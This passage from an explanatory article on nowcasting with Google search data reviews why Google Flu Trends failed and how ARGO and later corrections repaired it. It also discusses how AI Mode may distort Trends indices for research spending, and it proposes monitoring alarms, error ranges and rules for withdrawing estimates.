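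One proposed explanation, which Woloszko cites, is that news coverage prompted healthy people to search for flu. That fits the winter of 2012–13, though Google had already removed the general-interest searches by hand. Van Norden cites another, from a 2014 critique in *Science*, which is that Google keeps changing its search engine. Google's blog reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. The timing suggests a link, but nobody outside Google can tell whether any of those changes affected flu searches.

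Some searches also match flu only because both peak in winter. When Santillana and colleagues used Google Correlate to find the 100 searches that best matched the official figures up to March 2009, the list included "college basketball standings", "spring break dates" and "harlem globetrotters". A model that relies on such searches will underestimate a pandemic that arrives in spring. In a yearly series, shared trends cause the same kind of accidental match.

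The best-supported explanation is that Google did not refit the model as new official figures came in. Santillana and colleagues gave each of the 100 searches its own weight and re-estimated the weights every week with the LASSO. Their typical error in 2012–13 was 0.9 points instead of 2.2. But their model still overestimated the peak, at 7.7%, so refitting reduced the error from that winter's surge in searches but did not eliminate it.

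### Repairing it with recent official data

Yang, Santillana and Kou, in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, went further by adding past flu figures to the model. In outline, ARGO (AutoRegression with GOogle search data) estimates this week's flu level $y_t$ as

$$\hat y_t=\mu+\sum_j\alpha_j\,y_{t-j}+\sum_i\beta_i\,x_{i,t},$$

where $y_{t-j}$ is the official figure from $j$ weeks earlier and $x_{i,t}$ is this week's volume of search $i$. The past figures reach back far enough to capture the yearly flu cycle. Each week the researchers refit all the coefficients on the previous two years only, with a penalty that sets most of them to zero. On average, ARGO used 14 of 100 searches.

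The table shows each method's RMSE divided by the error from repeating last week's official figure. The whole period runs from March 2009 to July 2015.

| Method | Whole period | 2009 pandemic | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 0.77 | 4.45 |
| Three past weeks of official figures | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| The same, plus Google Flu Trends | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.28 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

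ARGO's error was 39% lower than that of the simplest forecast and 73% lower than that of Google Flu Trends. The 2009 figure for Flu Trends overstates its accuracy, because it comes from the revised model, which Google had fitted partly to those months. The comparison also does not isolate what the searches contributed, because ARGO uses both search data and more past flu figures than the three-week model.

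ARGO also corrected its errors quickly. It underestimated the start of the 2009 outbreak, but the following week it shifted weight from past figures to searches. In 2012–13 it missed the peak by one week, while Google Flu Trends missed it by about four. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with the unrevised official figures available at the time, and the accuracy barely changed.

The discredited Google Flu Trends estimates were still useful for tracking flu, as long as new official figures kept arriving to correct them. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) trained a model on the previous three weeks of Flu Trends estimates and official figures. The correction reduced the mean squared error by 44% over five seasons and by 80% in 2012–13, so the typical error fell by about 25% and 55%. The corrected estimates were closer to the final official figures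 than the CDC's own provisional figures were.

### One correction a year

The main condition that made this repair work is absent when the target is yearly. Suppose a change in Google's search pages in January 2026 immediately makes a model's estimates too high. The table shows when the first official figure that could reveal the error would appear, if current timetables hold.

| Target | First official figure affected | Delay after the change |
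|---|---|---|
| Weekly flu visits, United States | First week of January 2026 | One to three weeks |
| Quarterly GDP, Spain | First quarter of 2026 | About four months |
| Yearly research spending, OECD release | 2026, due in March 2028 | 27 months |
| Research spending, Switzerland | 2027, due in June 2029 | About three and a half years |

One official figure is rarely enough to establish that something has changed. Suppose the model's typical error was 3% before the change and every estimate is now another 3% too high. The average of $n$ errors has an uncertainty of $3/\sqrt n$ percent, so it takes four yearly totals before the added 3% is twice as large as its uncertainty. The OECD would publish the fourth in March 2031. With weekly data and independent errors, collecting four figures would take about a month.

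A two-year moving window also can't be used, because it would contain only two yearly totals per country. With a ten-year window, nine of the totals would still reflect the old relation after the first correction, so refitting would barely change the weights.

Research spending grows steadily, so past official figures help estimate each year's spending. But a forecast that repeats last year's growth also uses those figures, and it needs no search data. Quarterly company accounts could provide faster corrections, but only for business research.

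### The OECD tracker in 2020 and after

The OECD Weekly Tracker had a better chance of staying reliable than a model of research spending, because GDP figures are published every quarter. Its hardest test was the second quarter of 2020. In Woloszko's simulated forecasts, the tracker captured about 60% of the fall in GDP on average and got the direction right in every country except South Korea. Its average error was 3.9 percentage points, compared with a median fall of 10.4%. In the first quarter, the average error was 2.4 points but the median fall was only 0.1%, so the tracker was little use for measuring that quarter's change.

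In 2020 the tracker's error was still 41% lower than that of a model based on past GDP, compared with 8% lower in 2008–2010. Scaling up the estimates can't make up the missing 40%, because the size of the miss varied too much between countries. The tracker's error for the first half of 2020 was 9.8 points in the United Kingdom and 1.2 in Japan.

The tracker's main advantage was speed. France locked down on 17 March 2020. A consumer confidence figure published ten days later had fallen only from 104 to 103, because it covered February. The first standard statistics on March spending came out on 30 April, while search data were available within days. But the paper introducing the tracker appeared in November 2020, so these results show only what governments could have learned from it that spring.

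The OECD later stopped publishing the tracker. According to an undated notice on its website, staff are revising the tracker's data, software and methods to keep it relevant "in the post-COVID world" and will publish no new data in the meantime. Alphacast's *Activity*, a copy of the series on a commercial data platform, ends on 23 April 2023 and is labelled "discontinued", so the pause probably began that spring. The journal version of Woloszko's paper came out in 2024. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that the OECD has resumed publication.

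The notice gives no more detail about what went wrong. The pandemic changed what people bought, and Woloszko had already found a lasting shift away from services that involve social contact. A network trained on how searches related to GDP in earlier years could easily produce wrong estimates after such a change. The collection break of January 2022 may also have contributed.

### Questions that move to AI

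Yang and colleagues warned that ARGO would lose accuracy if a search engine abruptly changed how it works or how it displays health information. Google has since changed both. In May 2025 it launched AI Mode in the United States, which answers questions in a conversation. It also shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above ordinary search results.

Google's *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.* (May 2026) reports that AI Mode has more than a billion monthly users and that its queries have more than doubled every quarter since launch. These queries are on average three times as long as ordinary searches, and more than one in six use images, voice or video instead of text. AI Mode's share of searches still seems modest. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) puts it at 6.8% in October 2026, based on estimates from Similarweb, a web analytics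 company.

It is only partly clear whether Google Trends includes the questions people type into AI Mode. According to the May report, Trends data from AI Mode is not available on the public site. This most naturally means that the public index leaves the questions out, but it could mean only that the site doesn't show them separately. Google has not said whether they count towards the total by which it divides each term's searches. AI Mode also runs several searches of its own before answering, and Google's help page confirms that Trends filters those out.

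Other data from Google do not settle the matter. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Now Counting AI Mode Clicks, Impressions & Positions* explains that Search Console, a tool for website owners, counts AI Mode and treats each follow-up as a new query. But Search Console covers only the owner's own site. Advertisers see even less AI Mode activity. Kerhoas (2026), in *AI search activity is nearly invisible in Google Ads search terms reports*, analysed more than 400 advertising accounts and found no clear shift towards longer queries, a shift one would expect if the reports included much of AI Mode.

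The effect on the index depends on how many searches move to AI Mode and how Google counts them. Suppose 6.8% of all searches move and the index no longer matches them to any topic. The table shows how much the index for research grants would change, depending on how many searches about grants move.

| Searches about grants that move | If Google also removes moved searches from the total | If Google keeps them in the total |
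|---|---|---|
| None | +7.3% | 0% |
| 6.8% | 0% | −6.8% |
| 20% | −14.2% | −20% |

In the top left cell the index rises by 7.3% although people search for grants exactly as often as before. The bottom row is probably more accurate for research topics, because they suit long questions, such as which tax credits a small firm can claim. Education is also among the ten most common subjects in AI Mode, and many searches about research probably come from students.

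AI Mode may also create questions that nobody would have typed into a search box, which would inflate the total if Google counts them. Google says its AI features are the main reason queries are at an all-time high. But as Gadget Hacks points out, Google's figures do not separate growth in demand from changes in how it counts queries.

If a network's estimate falls by 0.2% when all its research topics fall by 1%, a 14.2% drop in those topics lowers the estimate by 2.8%. For American research spending in 2023, that would be $26 billion, more than half of the year's growth. The estimate could also be too high, since the network may have learned to associate falling searches about science with rising spending.

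The effect of AI Mode would build up slowly. Aboutorabi's AGT network uses searches from the three previous years, so its first estimate based entirely on full years of AI Mode will be for 2029. Using many search topics helps when a single series breaks, but it would not help much here because the change affects most topics at once.

All these figures cover only Google's own products. People also ask questions in separate assistants such as ChatGPT, and there is no public measurement of how many searches about research Google has lost to them.

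### A monitoring routine

Official totals arrive too late to reveal most problems, so the researcher has to watch the search data. Each month, they download the full series for every topic since 2004 on five separate days, average the five downloads, and save the raw files with the dates and settings. The model should always use the newest full download, but the old files let the researcher see when Google has revised past data.

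The check on revisions compares the average index for the last complete year with the same average in the previous month's files, after dividing each download by its own mean, as when averaging. If a typical month's sample contains 100 matching searches, sampling makes the two yearly averages differ by about 1.8%. An alarm at 5.5%, three times that difference, would go off by chance about twice a year across 57 topics checked monthly. An alarm at 3.7% would go off by chance about 31 times a year, and people would soon ignore it. Three or more topics would almost never trigger the 5.5% alarm in the same month by chance, so that would suggest Google has changed something.

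Zeros need a separate check because their number can rise suddenly, as it did for flu searches in 2024. The researcher should count them for each topic every month and investigate any month that had a nonzero score in an earlier download but is now zero.

Gradual shifts are harder to detect, because no single month looks unusual. A standard tool from factory quality control, the cumulative sum chart, adds up small deviations:

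$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-0.5).$$

Here $z_t$ is how many standard deviations this month's seasonally adjusted index is above its average over an earlier reference period. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches 5. This takes two months if the index jumps by three standard deviations and stays there, and about ten months if it rises by only one, which is still far quicker than waiting for an official total. A second sum with the sign of $z_t$ reversed detects falls. Monthly values are correlated, which causes extra false alarms, so the researcher should first run the chart on a stable past period and raise the threshold if necessary.

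Google's help page suggests comparing a trend with common searches, such as types of food or the weather, and this comparison can help identify the cause of an alarm. If searches for food and weather jump too, the total or the data collection has probably changed. If only the research topics fall, people may have lost interest in research or may be asking AI Mode about it instead, and it is impossible to tell which from the index alone.

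The researcher should also publish a benchmark forecast next to every estimate, such as a repeat of each country's last known growth rate. A simple linear model is also worth running. In the IMF paper *GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms*, Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn (2025) found that traditional models tended to beat machine learning at estimating current GDP, and that the best machine-learning methods were linear ones, the LASSO and the elastic net. If the network's estimate moves away from both simpler forecasts, the researcher should find out which topics caused it before publishing.

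### Error ranges and a rule for withdrawal

The range published with an estimate should come from past errors in pseudo-real-time tests, made with the same delay as the real forecast. The spread among ten networks is too narrow, because they share the same data and the same mistakes. If the next error is like the previous $n$, the chance that it falls between the smallest and largest of them is

$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

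A range from the lowest to the highest error in three test years has a 50% chance of including the next year's error, and a 90% chance requires 19 test years. Assuming that growth would match the previous year's gave American totals between 2.6% too low and 7.6% too high in 2020–2023, and a range based on those four errors would include the next one 60% of the time. The researcher should state this percentage with the range. The errors in monthly estimates are unknown, so the researcher can publish at most how much the results differ between methods of dividing the yearly total into months, labelled as disagreement between methods.

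A bad estimate left online can do harm because people start to rely on it. Santillana and colleagues note that the head of the CDC's flu surveillance team told *Nature News* she monitored Google Flu Trends "all the time", and that some researchers had begun to use its estimates as if they were the true flu figures. The conditions for withdrawing an estimate should therefore be in writing before the first one appears. For research spending, they could be:

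1. Three or more topics trigger the revision alarm in the same month, or Google announces a change in how it collects the data.
2. The cumulative sum for the research topics reaches its threshold and the cause is unknown.
3. A new official total falls outside the published range.
4. The benchmark has been more accurate than the model for three official totals in a row.

The last condition is the weakest. A model as good as the benchmark would fail it one time in eight, and a model that does worse than the benchmark in 80% of years would still pass it about half the time. It also takes at least three years to apply, so the alarms on the search data have to detect most failures.

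When any condition is met, the researcher replaces the estimate with the benchmark forecast, explains why, and keeps the old estimates available with their dates. The researcher should bring the model back only after it has beaten the benchmark on saved vintages from both before and after the change. Because the series has only one total a year, this could easily take until the 2030s.
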